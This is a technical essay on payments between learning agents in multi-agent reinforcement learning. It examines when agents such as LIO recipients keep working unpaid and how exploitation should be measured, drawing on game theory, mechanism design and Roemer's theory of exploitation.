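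A far smaller incentive would have kept both agents from falling below their baselines. The cleaner needed about 5 to match its baseline, and the harvester could have given away 35 before falling below its own. Totals in this range work out to roughly 0.1 to 0.7 per step, which is 30% of the range open to LIO, compared with 5% in the modified Escape Room, so a narrow range of suitable incentives can't explain the failure. The more likely cause is LIO's tiny cost weight, because giving away 100 lowers the harvester's incentive objective by only 0.01, as much as losing a hundredth of an apple.

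The arrangement wasn't stable either. According to Chelărescu, the cleaner stopped cooperating as soon as the harvester tried to pay less. The lever-puller in Escape Room, by contrast, kept working without pay. The cleaner's response suggests that the minimum fair payment of 5 would not have kept it at the river. Once the water is clean and apples are growing, an agent that leaves the river to pick them may well earn more than the 5 it would get from independent learning, until the waste builds up again.

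### How strong is the evidence?

The direct evidence is one master's thesis, which tested one algorithm on two small games with two agents each. Chelărescu plots one curve for each agent and reports neither the number of runs nor the spread between them. His Escape Room curves probably come from a single run, because they stay apart, and averaging many runs by agent number would have mixed the two roles and brought the curves together.

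A single run is enough to show that an outcome is possible. In Escape Room, the finding hardly depends on the comparison with independent learners, because any agent can secure a return of 0 by standing still and paying nothing. The same is true in Cleanup, where the harvester's return would have been 60 higher if it had done nothing. The losses are also too large to be artefacts of exploration. An unpaid lever-puller loses about 1 per episode, and the difference in exploration between LIO and independent learners accounts for roughly 0.17.

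The results in the thesis don't establish how often LIO agents exploit one another in the modified game. It could be in nearly every run or in one run out of ten. The thesis also plots returns without showing payments separately, so readers have to infer the timing and size of the payments from the returns and from Chelărescu's description.

The default settings make the experiments easy to repeat but limit how far the results generalize. A higher cost weight or a lower cap on payments might have prevented the harvester's loss, so the Cleanup result is evidence about LIO in one configuration more than about payments between agents in general. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) tested LIO in four social dilemmas, found that it struggled in all of them, and listed the need to set the scale of the gifts by hand as one difficulty.

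Small differences in implementation can also change results. *IQ-Flow* (2023) tried to reproduce a published result for a central incentive designer in a version of Escape Room with ten agents, five of whom must pull the lever. The method had reached the best possible total of 45 in the original experiment, but in the new implementation it did about as well as ordinary policy gradient. Results from a thesis that uses one codebase could likewise be wrong in either direction, so a replication would be useful.

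### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication. No paper from 2025 or 2026 on learned payments seems to compare each agent's return, including payments, with what the agent would earn by learning independently. Researchers have rerun LIO since the thesis, but to answer other questions.

Altmann and colleagues trained it 20 times in each game and reported 95% confidence intervals, statistical information that the thesis lacks. But their main measures describe cooperation, such as the share of rounds in which both players of the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate, so an unpaid lever-puller would count as a success. *PIMbot* (2023) used LIO in a robot simulation of Escape Room with two and four players and added an adversarial agent that reversed its own learning to lower the group's reward. The experiment compares the sabotaged group with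 ordinary LIO agents. In the thesis, by contrast, the lever-puller lost out to a partner that was only pursuing its own reward.

Studies of fairness look at individual returns, but they usually compare the agents with one another. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) measures fairness by individual rewards only, and notes that an earlier study found improved fairness when it counted gifts as well. Including payments can reverse which agent appears better off. In the thesis's Cleanup experiment, the harvester gets about 40 from apples and the cleaner gets none, but with payments included, the harvester has −60 and the cleaner has 100.

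*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) is the nearest recent comparison in the same games, but it involves no payments. It trains agents that care about how others are doing but cannot see the others' rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward and uses that prediction to judge how well the others are doing. The paper compares these agents with independent learners in Escape Room, Cleanup and a harvesting game, and reports the worst-off agent's return as well as the total. The most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing. In Escape Room, the same agents kept ending up in the role that carries a penalty until the researchers gave each agent a running record of who had done better in earlier episodes.

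An uneven division of labour can arise even without payments between agents, which makes it harder to blame payments for every case in which one agent does the work and another collects the reward. An agent that earns almost nothing is not necessarily exploited, because it might have earned no more as an independent learner. Mohamed and colleagues found that their best agents beat independent learners on the group's total return and on Nash welfare, a measure based on the product of the agents' returns, which drops sharply when any return is near zero. Neither result rules out that a particular agent earned less than it would have as an independent learner.

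*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests payments between players and compares the results with the unmodified game, but its players are large language models. They can sign contracts that move reward from one player to another depending on what each does, without creating any new reward. In the unmodified Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 2, all the models defected. Contracts were among the most effective of the four remedies tested. The benchmark reports average payoffs over many pairings of models, and such an average can rise even if one party to a contract ends up with less than 1. The models also decide how to play by reading the terms, rather than by learning from payments over thousands of episodes. This kind of test could therefore reveal a bad contract, but not an agent that learned a task while it was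 being paid and kept doing it after the payments stopped.

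## Why can payment stop while the work continues?

A recipient that always chose its best action would not work at a loss. In Escape Room, pulling the lever lowers an agent's reward by 1 and standing still leaves it unchanged, so such an agent would pull for a payment of 1.1 and stand still for a payment of 0.9. The lever-puller in Chelărescu's thesis kept pulling without payment. This was possible because a learning agent acts on a policy shaped by past rewards, and that policy can change far more slowly than the payment.

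### Agents that see the offer first

The delay is a product of how an agent learns, and some learning agents don't have it. Liu and Ratliff (2025), in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, study a game in which one party, the principal, pays another to choose among several options. In every round the principal announces an incentive for each option. The agent sees the offers, adds each one to its own estimate of what that option will earn it, and takes the option with the highest sum. The smallest incentive that secures a given option is therefore

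agent's highest estimate − its estimate for that option

An agent that has learned that pulling the lever costs 1 and standing still costs 0 needs a payment of at least 1 in every round. If the offer drops below 1, it stops pulling in that same round. The agent can still lose by misjudging its own rewards. If costs varied and a few lucky rounds made the lever seem to cost only 0.6, the agent would accept 0.7 and lose 0.3 per pull on average, but further pulls would correct the estimate.

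LIO recipients commit to an action before the others decide what to pay for it, so they can't refuse to act because the payment is too low. They also learn from their total reward, which includes payments. Being paid for pulling the lever therefore makes them more likely to pull it again, and their policy still reflects this after the payments stop.

### How slowly the recipient stops

In the Prisoner's Dilemma analysis by Yang and colleagues, a recipient becomes more likely to cooperate only while the payment for cooperating exceeds the payment for defecting by more than 1. If a giver cuts that difference from 1.5 to 0.5, the recipient's probability of cooperating starts to fall at the next update, but only by a small step, so an agent that cooperated 99% of the time still cooperates almost as often. If payments stop altogether and each update then lowers the probability by 0.01, the probability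 takes 49 updates to fall from 0.99 to 0.5.

That analysis adjusts the probability directly. LIO's actual policies are neural networks that produce scores and convert them into probabilities with a softmax function, and this makes a large difference near certainty. A simplified model with one parameter shows why. Suppose the recipient either pulls the lever at a cost of 1 or stands still, and let it pull with probability

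p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

where θ is the parameter it learns. If it receives x for each pull, its expected return is p(x − 1), and a policy-gradient update with learning rate β changes θ by

β × p(1 − p) × (x − 1)

The last factor is the net gain from pulling, which is negative when x is below 1. The factor p(1 − p) controls how fast θ changes. It is 0.25 when the agent pulls half the time, but only 0.0099 when the agent pulls 99% of the time, because a change in θ then barely alters how often the agent pulls.

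With x at 0 and many small steps treated as continuous change, the number of updates needed to bring p down to 0.5 is

(o − 1/o + 2 ln o) / β

where o is the starting odds of pulling, p/(1 − p). With β at 0.01, this gives about 1,330 updates from p = 0.9 and about 10,800 from p = 0.99. Most of that time passes with little visible change. After 5,000 unpaid updates, an agent that started at 0.99 still pulls 98% of the time. The decline becomes rapid only near the end, so a training curve that stops early could make a temporary delay look like a permanent habit.

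The delay also depends on how much the agent loses by working, so small underpayments last longest. If the giver pays 0.5 instead of nothing, each pull loses half as much and the decline takes twice as long, about 21,600 updates from 0.99. If the better alternative were worth 10 more than the job, the decline would take only about 1,080. This may help explain why the cleaner in the thesis quit as soon as its pay fell, since it could pick apples instead, while the lever-puller could only avoid a loss of 1.

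*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) also reports that softmax policy gradient has serious trouble adapting when rewards change, even in very simple settings. It proposes changing one line of the standard algorithm to bring it closer to Hedge, an older method that gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with its accumulated payoff. In the lever example, Hedge's update omits the factor p(1 − p), so each unpaid update lowers θ by the full 0.01. Lowering p from 0.99 to 0.5 then takes about 460 updates.

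However, Hedge also has a delay, because it never discards old payoffs. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) tested it on a version of rock-paper-scissors whose payoffs changed every 3,000 iterations. Hedge moved quickly towards the first equilibrium but much more slowly after each change, because its accumulated values still centred on the old one. A recipient using Hedge that had received 2 per pull for 1,000 updates would need another 1,000 unpaid updates just to become undecided again.

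| How the recipient chooses | Unpaid updates for p to fall from 0.99 to 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Best response to an offer it can see | None |
| Probability adjusted directly | 49 |
| Accumulated payoffs (Hedge) | 460 |
| Softmax policy gradient | 10,800 |

A learning rate of 0.01 means slightly different things in the last three rows, so only the rough sizes are worth comparing, and even those may not carry over to real training. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) trained agents with the same one-parameter policy and a stated step size of 0.01 in a Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting always gains 1. An outside payer brought the agents to mutual cooperation 98.7% of the time. After the experimenters switched the payer off, the agents should have needed about 16,000 updates to become undecided, according to the formula. Instead, mutual cooperation fell to 0.48%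 within 4,000 episodes. The agents evidently took steps at least four times larger than the model assumes. LIO's networks, with thousands of parameters, could change even faster.

### Why the giver cuts the payment

The delay gives a giver the chance to stop paying, but the giver also needs a reason to stop. According to Chelărescu, giving reduces the giver's own reward, so a giver that learns it can drop a payment without retaliation will drop it. LIO's update can produce the same result even if the giver has learned nothing about retaliation, because it accounts only for the recipient's next update.

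The same simplified model shows what the giver gains from a slightly larger payment. Let v be what the giver gains when the recipient pulls. A small increase in x raises the recipient's next θ by β × p(1 − p) times the increase, and a small rise in θ raises the probability of pulling by p(1 − p) times the rise. The benefit of paying slightly more is therefore about

v × β × [p(1 − p)]²

The factor appears twice because the payment has to change the parameter, which then has to change the behaviour. The giver pays whenever the recipient pulls, so a small increase in x raises its costs by αp per unit of x, where α is the weight LIO places on payments.

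| Probability of pulling | Benefit of paying more, relative to p = 0.5 | Marginal cost | Unpaid updates to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5α | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1/7.7 | 0.9α | 1,330 |
| 0.99 | about 1/640 | 0.99α | 10,800 |
| 0.999 | about 1/63,000 | 0.999α | 101,000 |

Payment is most worthwhile to the giver while the recipient is undecided. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the benefit of paying falls about 640-fold while the cost nearly doubles. Once the recipient is reliable, extra payment produces almost no extra work, so a giver that weighs benefit against cost reduces the payment. The recipient is slowest to respond at this point, so the giver sees almost no immediate harm from the cut.

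The giver's calculation includes the loss from the recipient's next small adjustment but leaves out the many later adjustments that eventually end the work. Yang and colleagues describe this as an open problem and suggest that a giver could hold its incentives fixed and calculate their effect over a whole sequence of recipient updates. The giver might then keep providing incentives, because its calculation would include the eventual collapse. It might also learn how long it could withhold them before the work stopped.

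### Can the cost weight explain both failures?

In the thesis, the giver paid too little in Escape Room and far too much in Cleanup. LIO's default cost weights, 1 in Escape Room and 0.0001 in Cleanup, offer a possible explanation. In the simplified model, a giver raises its payment as long as

v × β × [p(1 − p)]² > αp

A high weight reverses this inequality early, before the recipient is fully reliable. With a very low weight, the inequality can hold until the recipient is close to certain, and by then the payment may have reached the maximum. The two weights would therefore push the two games towards opposite errors, as observed.

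This is an inference from the LIO appendix, and the numbers shouldn't be read literally. With a door reward of 10 and the policy learning rate of 0.0001 that LIO uses in Escape Room, the two sides of the inequality are equal when p = 0.5 and α = 0.000125. An α of 1 is 8,000 times higher, so by this calculation the giver would never start paying. LIO agents do pay in Escape Room, partly because the cost has its own Adam optimiser, which rescales the updates. Multiplying the whole cost by 10,000 would therefore hardly change the optimiser's steps. The learning rates matter more, and the cost has the lower one.

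The simplified model describes a giver that takes plain gradient steps better than it describes LIO as implemented, because Adam also changes the giver's updates. If the benefit of paying shrinks gradually, Adam can scale the smaller updates back up and cancel much of the 640-fold fall. Payments would then drop mainly when the estimated benefit becomes too erratic to outweigh the cost's steady push toward paying less.

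Yang and colleagues mention the separate optimiser only for Escape Room, so the low weight may have a more direct effect in Cleanup. The explanation for Escape Room is weaker. A simple test would be to repeat the thesis experiments with several weights in Cleanup and several cost learning rates in Escape Room. If the explanation is right, a higher weight should reduce the harvester's loss, and a lower cost learning rate should make the lever-puller's payments last longer.

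### What exploration does

In the asymmetric Escape Room, Yang and colleagues attribute the recipient's underpaid work partly to its declining exploration rate. An agent that rarely tries other actions has few chances to discover that one of them is better.

How much this matters depends on the learning rule. A plain policy-gradient learner can learn to stop pulling the lever without trying the alternative, because each unpaid pull has a return of −1 and makes pulling slightly less likely. An actor-critic learner updates its policy based on the difference between each return and its critic's prediction. Once the critic predicts −1 for an unpaid pull, another −1 leaves the policy unchanged. The learner has to stand still occasionally to discover that doing so returns 0.

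LIO keeps agents exploring by mixing the learned policy with random choices. If 10% of the choices in the two-action model are random, an agent with p at 0.99 pulls about 94% of the time, but p takes about 12,000 updates to fall to 0.5 instead of 10,800. The fall is slower because the random choices stay the same whatever the agent learns, so the update depends only on the other 90%. To shorten the delay, a designer would have to keep the learned probability itself away from certainty. LIO includes a small bonus for unpredictable policies, but at its Escape Room setting of 0.01, the bonus would speed up the decline by less than 5% in this model.

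Exploration also affects what the giver learns. When the harvester in Cleanup began to reward misses, only 5% of choices were random. Yang and colleagues argue that a higher minimum rate of exploration can prevent such mistakes, because the giver still faces a partner that may not cooperate. They point to Escape Room, where the minimum was 10% with two agents and 30% with three. More exploration keeps the giver paying for the right action, but it doesn't ensure that the payments are large enough.

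More exploration also has drawbacks, because random actions waste moves and can attract payments for the wrong behaviour. Around episode 30,000 of one Cleanup experiment, an agent that had been cleaning consistently stopped for a while. Yang and colleagues suggest that rewards for wrong actions during exploration can cause such lapses.

### What the recipient loses overall

A recipient that works unpaid now may have earned a surplus earlier. In the simplified model the two are linked exactly. The same net payment, x − 1, determines both what the recipient earns from a pull and how far its policy moves, so its total return between any two points in training is

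[(θ + e^θ at the end) − (θ + e^θ at the start)] / β

This total doesn't depend on when the payments came or how large each one was. With β at 0.01, an agent that goes from p = 0.5 to p = 0.99 gains about 10,300. If payment then stops and p falls back to 0.5, the agent loses that amount and its total returns to zero. As long as it pulls more often than it did at the start, it is still ahead of an agent that stood still throughout.

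This also means that the recipient can't be underpaid forever while its policy stays the same. If p ends a long stretch where it began, the total return over that stretch is zero, so payments must have covered the cost on average. Unpaid work in this model is therefore always temporary, though it may last a very long time. The result holds only while the agent keeps learning in small, accurate steps. If a designer freezes the policy after training, as is common when a system is deployed, the agent will pull the lever unpaid indefinitely, and its losses will eventually cancel out its earlier gains.

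An agent that knows how the other learns can cause such a transition on purpose. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) analyses a principal who hires a learning agent for T rounds and can change its pay at any time. Most of the paper's results concern mean-based learners, such as Hedge. These learners track what each action would have earned so far and rarely choose one whose total is far below the highest.

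In their main example, a project is worth 1 to the principal if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent has three levels of effort:

| Effort | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| High | 1/2 | 1 |

The principal pays only for success. With the same contract in every round, it can keep at most 1/3 per round on average. It can keep more by paying slightly more than 2/3 per success for the first half of the rounds and nothing for the second half.

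During the first half, the agent chooses high effort and earns about 1/6 per round, or T/12 in total. At the halfway point, high and medium effort have nearly the same record, each about T/12 ahead of doing nothing. When the pay stops, high effort's record falls by 1/2 per round and medium effort's by only 1/6. The agent therefore drops to medium effort, whose lead over doing nothing lasts exactly until the end. In each of these rounds the agent loses 1/6, while the principal gets half a success without paying for it. The agent's total is about zero. The principal's total is 5T/12, a quarter more than the T/3 it could get from a fixed contract.

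By the per-episode measure, this agent is exploited in every round of the second half, but over the whole period it does about as well as if it had never worked. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that paying first and then stopping is the principal's best strategy whenever pay is a fixed share of the project's reward. They also show that, compared with the best fixed contract, this strategy leaves both sides better off for some projects, though in many other cases it leaves the agent worse off. So the fact that payment stopped does not by itself show that the agent was worse off overall.

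The more a mean-based agent is paid early on, the longer it can keep working unpaid. If an agent receives 2 per pull for 1,000 rounds, pulling the lever builds up a lead of 1,000 over standing still and stays ahead for nearly 1,000 unpaid rounds. At 1.1 per pull, the lead is 100 and lasts a tenth as long.

The principal in this theory is much more capable than a LIO giver because it plans the whole sequence and knows when the game will end. If it is unsure of the end date, its advantage over a fixed contract shrinks, because stopping payment too early lets the agent's lead run out and stopping too late wastes money. LIO looks only one update ahead, so any similar pattern in its results comes from the update rule rather than from a strategy.

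### When payment can safely end

In games where mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, payment only has to get cooperation started. After that, an agent that cooperates without pay is acting in its own interest, so its work doesn't depend on its policy being slow to change.

Baumann and colleagues tested this in three games, each starting with two agents that cooperated 25% of the time. For the first 4,000 episodes, an outside planner could add rewards or impose fines of up to 3. The agents then played another 4,000 episodes without the planner. All three games gave each player a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, but they differed in what each player got when only one cooperated.

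| Game | Lone defector gets | Lone cooperator gets | Mutual cooperation, never paid | With planner | After planner stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 0 | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.5 | 2 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 0 | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In Stag Hunt, cooperating is the better choice if the partner cooperates more than half the time. The agents started below that level and, without help, learned to defect. The planner only had to raise cooperation above that level. After that, each agent earned 3 by cooperating and would have earned 2 by defecting, so the incentives could end without loss to either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent earned 4 by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating, and cooperation collapsed once the incentives ended.

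When the planner could only move reward from one player to the other, so that the players funded the incentives themselves, mutual cooperation in Stag Hunt averaged 69.2% and varied enormously between runs. It stayed at 91.4% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Transfers were therefore least reliable at starting cooperation in Stag Hunt, the game in which payments could most safely end. Baumann and colleagues suggest that escaping mutual defection in Stag Hunt requires changing both players' rewards in the same direction, which a transfer can't do.

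Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, prove a more general result about payments from outside. They assume only that the players are no-regret learners, whose average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero over time. In a game where the players choose once and simultaneously, a mediator can guide them to any equilibrium in which each player has one definite action. It makes two kinds of payment:

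- A small bonus to each player for choosing the target action.
- Compensation to a player that chose the target action when somebody else did not.

The compensation works like insurance. It makes the target action each player's best choice whatever the others do, but no compensation is due once everyone chooses that action. Only the bonus remains, and the mediator can set it lower for longer games. With standard learning methods, the guaranteed upper limit on the average payment shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so a tenfold reduction takes 10,000 times as many rounds. The total payment still has to grow with the length of the game. Zhang and colleagues show that no fixed sum works for every length, because the players can stay at a worse equilibrium until the money runs out.

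This result doesn't help in a social dilemma where the cooperative outcome isn't an equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz, whom Zhang and colleagues cite, observed in 2004 that only Nash equilibria can be secured with promises that never have to be paid. In LIO's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player needs an incentive of at least 1 in every round to keep cooperating. The two can pay each other, so the payments cancel out and both do better than under mutual defection. In Escape Room, only the lever-puller bears a cost, so payment has to go one way for as long as it keeps pulling.

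Fines can reduce actual payments even in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The planner in the experiment by Baumann and colleagues first rewarded cooperation. Once defection had become rare, it switched to punishing defection, which it seldom had to do, so the amounts it handed out fell towards zero. Cooperation still depended on the threat of a fine, since it collapsed after the planner stopped. LIO agents can't use fines this way because their incentives are never negative.

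Chicken falls between the other two games. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium, because a player can raise its reward from 3 to 3.5 by defecting. But its partner then gets 2 by continuing to cooperate and only 1 by defecting too, so the partner's best choice is to keep cooperating without payment, however quickly it learns. Agents that never received incentives usually ended up with the same split, one earning 3.5 and the other 2. Whether the unpaid cooperator is worse off than it would have been alone therefore depends on which of those two rewards it would have earned.

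## Is being worse off than alone the right test?

An unpaid cooperator in Chicken earns 2. It has lost 1.5 if it would otherwise have been the lone defector, and nothing if it would have been the cooperator anyway. Chelărescu's definition doesn't determine which case applies, because its baseline is whatever a second training run happens to produce. The choice of baseline can also decide whether an agent counts as exploited in other games. An agent that gains a little while its partner takes nearly everything scores zero for exploitation, however unfair the division looks.

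### Five meanings of "alone"

In the original two-agent Escape Room, with a door reward of 10, an agent that pulls the lever and receives x has a return of −1 + x. The smallest fair payment is the x that brings this return up to the baseline, so it depends on what "alone" means:

| Meaning of "alone" | Lever-puller's baseline | Smallest fair payment |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone learns independently, and both rush to the door | −1 | 0 |
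| Only this agent refuses incentives | −1 if it refuses from the start, 0 if it refuses later | 0 or 1 |
| The most it can guarantee itself, whatever its partner does | 0 | 1 |
| Equilibrium of the game without payments | 0 | 1 |
| Best fixed policy in hindsight, with its partner always at the door | 0 | 1 |

**Everyone learns independently.** This is Chelărescu's baseline, and it suits a designer deciding whether to let a group of agents pay one another at all. But independent learners can play badly, as when they rush to a closed door. Chelărescu avoided this problem by lowering the door reward to 1.1, where all five baselines are 0, and remarks that other games might need a different way to show what agents could have achieved. He could also have kept the original game and used an agent that stands still as the baseline, because an unpaid lever-puller gets 1 less than that agent whatever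 the door reward.

**Only this agent refuses.** An agent deciding whether to accept incentives needs to know what would happen if it alone refused them. With two agents, if one neither accepts nor sends incentives from the start, its partner learns only from environmental rewards, so both learn independently. If the agent refuses later, when its partner has already learned to go to the door, the agent can learn to stand still and earn 0.

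With more agents, refusing can be far more attractive. In a three-agent Escape Room, suppose one agent at the lever lets the other two leave for 10 each. If one agent refuses incentives, the other two can still make a deal, and the refuser leaves with 10. This is true of each agent, so the three baselines add up to 30. But the game yields only 19 in total, so however the agents share it, their shortfalls add up to at least 11. At least one agent always counts as exploited, because the baseline includes the reward for free-riding on a deal between the others.

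One possible baseline is **the most an agent can guarantee itself**, which game theorists call its security level. In Escape Room it is 0, because standing still never brings a penalty and any move might. In Chicken it is 2, because a cooperator gets 3 or 2 and a defector might get only 1. By this standard, a cooperator that receives no incentives and earns 2 in Chicken is not exploited, whichever role it would have had in a game without incentives. In small games, researchers can calculate the security level from the rules, without a second training run. In larger games, they would have to estimate it, for example by training opponents to make the agent's return as low as possible.

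The security level is a poor test of exploitation where others can do a lot of damage. In the apple-collecting game Gathering, a rival can keep removing an agent from play with its beam, so the agent's security level may be close to zero. The agent would then not count as exploited even if it handed over most of its apples to be left alone.

The single-step Escape Room has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both agents stand still and earn 0. An agent always loses 1 point by pulling the lever and loses nothing by standing still, so no agent pulls without an incentive. If no one pulls, going to the door is pointless too. Two agents that both go to the door are making a mistake, because either could do better by standing still.

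But many games have several equilibria. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, studies one in which two players must match each other's choice. Matching on one option pays the first player 4 and the second 1, matching on the other pays each of them 2, and failing to match pays nothing. If the second player gets 1, it does as well as in the first equilibrium but 1 worse than in the second. Repeating a game adds many more equilibria. By the folk theorem, which the paper cites, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player at least what it can guarantee itself. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection and mutual cooperation can both be equilibria, so "the equilibrium" doesn't identify a single baseline.

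Bargaining theory avoids this by specifying a disagreement point, what each side gets if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over that point. In Escape Room, if both agents get 0 without a deal, that product is (x − 1)(10 − x). It is largest at a payment of 5.5, which splits the surplus equally. But if, without a deal, the lever-puller would stand still while its partner kept rushing to the closed door, the disagreement values would be 0 and −1. The payment would rise to 6, giving the lever-puller 5 and its partner 4. The disagreement point affects both how agents split the surplus and the smallest payment that leaves neither worse off.

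**The best fixed policy in hindsight**, the baseline used to define regret, is the single policy that would have earned the most if the other agents' actions had stayed the same. It needs only one training run and works well when the environment doesn't react to the agent.

Because other agents do react, this baseline, like exploitability, can make cooperation itself look like a loss. If two agents cooperate without payment in LIO's Prisoner's Dilemma, each scores 1 less than the baseline, though neither could have kept that extra point for long by defecting against a partner that learns.

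For most experiments, the security level is the best minimum to require, because an agent that falls below it could have done better without anyone else's help. Independent learning is a useful second comparison, provided the learning rule stays the same. When the two differ, as they do by 1 in the original Escape Room, the independent learners may have been making a mistake.

### The participation condition

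Economists use a similar test when they design a mechanism, a set of rules that turns participants' reports of what they want into a decision and payments. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, call a mechanism individually rational if every participant that reports truthfully ends up with

value of the outcome to the participant − its payment ≥ 0

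whatever the others report. The zero represents the value of staying out. If we replace it with an agent's baseline and apply the condition to every episode, we get Chelărescu's condition for zero exploitation.

The economists' condition constrains the rules before anyone takes part, whereas Chelărescu's formula measures the outcome afterwards. For mechanisms that involve chance, Ng and colleagues apply the condition to expected values, so an agent can lose in some episodes as long as it doesn't lose on average. This standard is also sensible for noisy training runs.

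Designers have to impose the condition separately, because an efficient mechanism can leave a worker unpaid. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism chooses the option with the highest total value and makes it worthwhile for everyone to report truthfully. In a common version, each participant pays

the most the others could get from any option − what they get from the chosen option

Suppose such a mechanism decides whether the agents in Escape Room should cooperate or stand still. Cooperation is worth 10 to the agent at the door and −1 to the lever-puller, so the mechanism chooses it. The agent at the door pays the mechanism 1, because the lever-puller would have preferred the 0 from standing still. The lever-puller pays nothing, because the agent at the door already gets its best outcome. The lever-puller also receives nothing, so it ends with −1.

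Ng and colleagues state that this version is individually rational if no participant places a negative value on any option. A lever-puller does, and so does the seller in their example of a sale, who loses the item. So even a mechanism that makes the best decision for the group can leave such an agent worse off than if it had not taken part.

### Can an agent be exploited if it gains?

Individual rationality guarantees an agent what it would get alone, but lets its partner take everything above that. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that one player can force an unequal division of the payoffs in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without sending any payments. In the paper's version, mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0.

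One player, the extortioner, chooses an extortion factor, here 3. It then makes its long-run gain over mutual defection three times its opponent's, using only what happened in the previous round:

| Previous round | Extortioner's gain over 1 | Opponent's gain over 1 | Extortioner's gain − 3 × opponent's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
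| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the number in the fourth column divided by 26, plus 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated. After mutual cooperation, for example, the chance is 1 − 4/26, or 11/13.

The fourth column therefore controls how much the extortioner's tendency to cooperate changes from one round to the next. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because that tendency can't rise or fall forever. The fourth column must then average zero too, so the extortioner's average gain is three times its opponent's, whatever the opponent does.

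If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The opponent gets 3 in those rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 1.91. The extortioner gets 3 in those rounds and 5 in the rest, an average of 3.73. Their combined gain over mutual defection is 3.64 per round, and the opponent gets a quarter of it.

The opponent can't improve its share by defecting, because if it always defects, the extortioner soon does the same and both earn 1. Anything that raises the opponent's return raises the extortioner's gain three times as much, so an opponent that maximizes only its own return does best by cooperating fully. Press and Dyson simulated opponents that improved their own scores in small steps, much as a policy-gradient learner does, against an extortion factor of 5. Every opponent they tried reached its maximum possible return, 1.59, while the extortioner earned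 3.94, though they had no proof that this always happens.

An opponent that expects the extortioner to adapt can instead refuse to cooperate. Press and Dyson compare its position to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. With an extortion factor of 3, refusing lowers the opponent's payoff by 0.91 per round and the extortioner's by 2.73. That may lead the extortioner to offer better terms, but if its strategy is fixed, the opponent gives up payoff and gains nothing.

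*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that strategies of this kind don't last in an evolving population. One problem is that when two extortioners meet, each one's gain has to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gain nothing. But this instability doesn't help an opponent already facing an extortioner.

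By Chelărescu's measure, the opponent isn't exploited. It earns 1.91 per round, while independent learners would normally defect and earn 1, which is also the most a player can guarantee itself. Measured against the hindsight baseline, the opponent loses 1.64 per round, because constant defection would have earned 3.55 against the extortioner's actual moves. But the opponent could not have earned 3.55, because the extortioner would have stopped cooperating in response to constant defection. Any argument that the opponent is exploited would therefore have to rest on its share of the gain being too small.

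### Roemer's withdrawal test

The economist John Roemer's theory of exploitation is close in form to Chelărescu's. In *New Directions in the Marxian Theory of Exploitation and Class*, Roemer imagines that a group leaves the economy and asks what it could achieve on its own. If its members would be better off, he considers the group exploited. In game theory, an arrangement under which no group is exploited in this sense belongs to the core, the set of outcomes that no group can improve on by withdrawing.

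The answer depends on what the group can take with it, and Roemer gives different rules for different kinds of exploitation:

- **Feudal exploitation:** the group leaves with what it already owns. Serfs who kept their family plots would have the same amount to consume without having to work for the lord, so they are exploited.
- **Capitalist exploitation:** the group leaves with an equal share per head of all property that can change hands, such as land and machines. Workers who would do better with such a share are exploited, even if they would starve with only what they own now.

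Chelărescu's test resembles the feudal rule, because independent learners keep whatever positions and abilities the game gives them. This matters in an extended Escape Room where four agents can all pull levers but only two of them own a door, and each door needs its own lever-puller. If the owners pay the other two agents 2 each to pull, each owner earns 8 and each lever-puller earns 1.

If the lever-pullers withdrew with only what they own, they would have no door and earn 0, so they aren't exploited under the feudal rule. If they could take one of the two doors with them, one could pull the lever while the other went out the door. They would then have 9 to share, or 4.5 each, so they are exploited under the capitalist rule. The owners would be left with one door and 9 between them instead of 16, so they gain from the current arrangement at the lever-pullers' expense.

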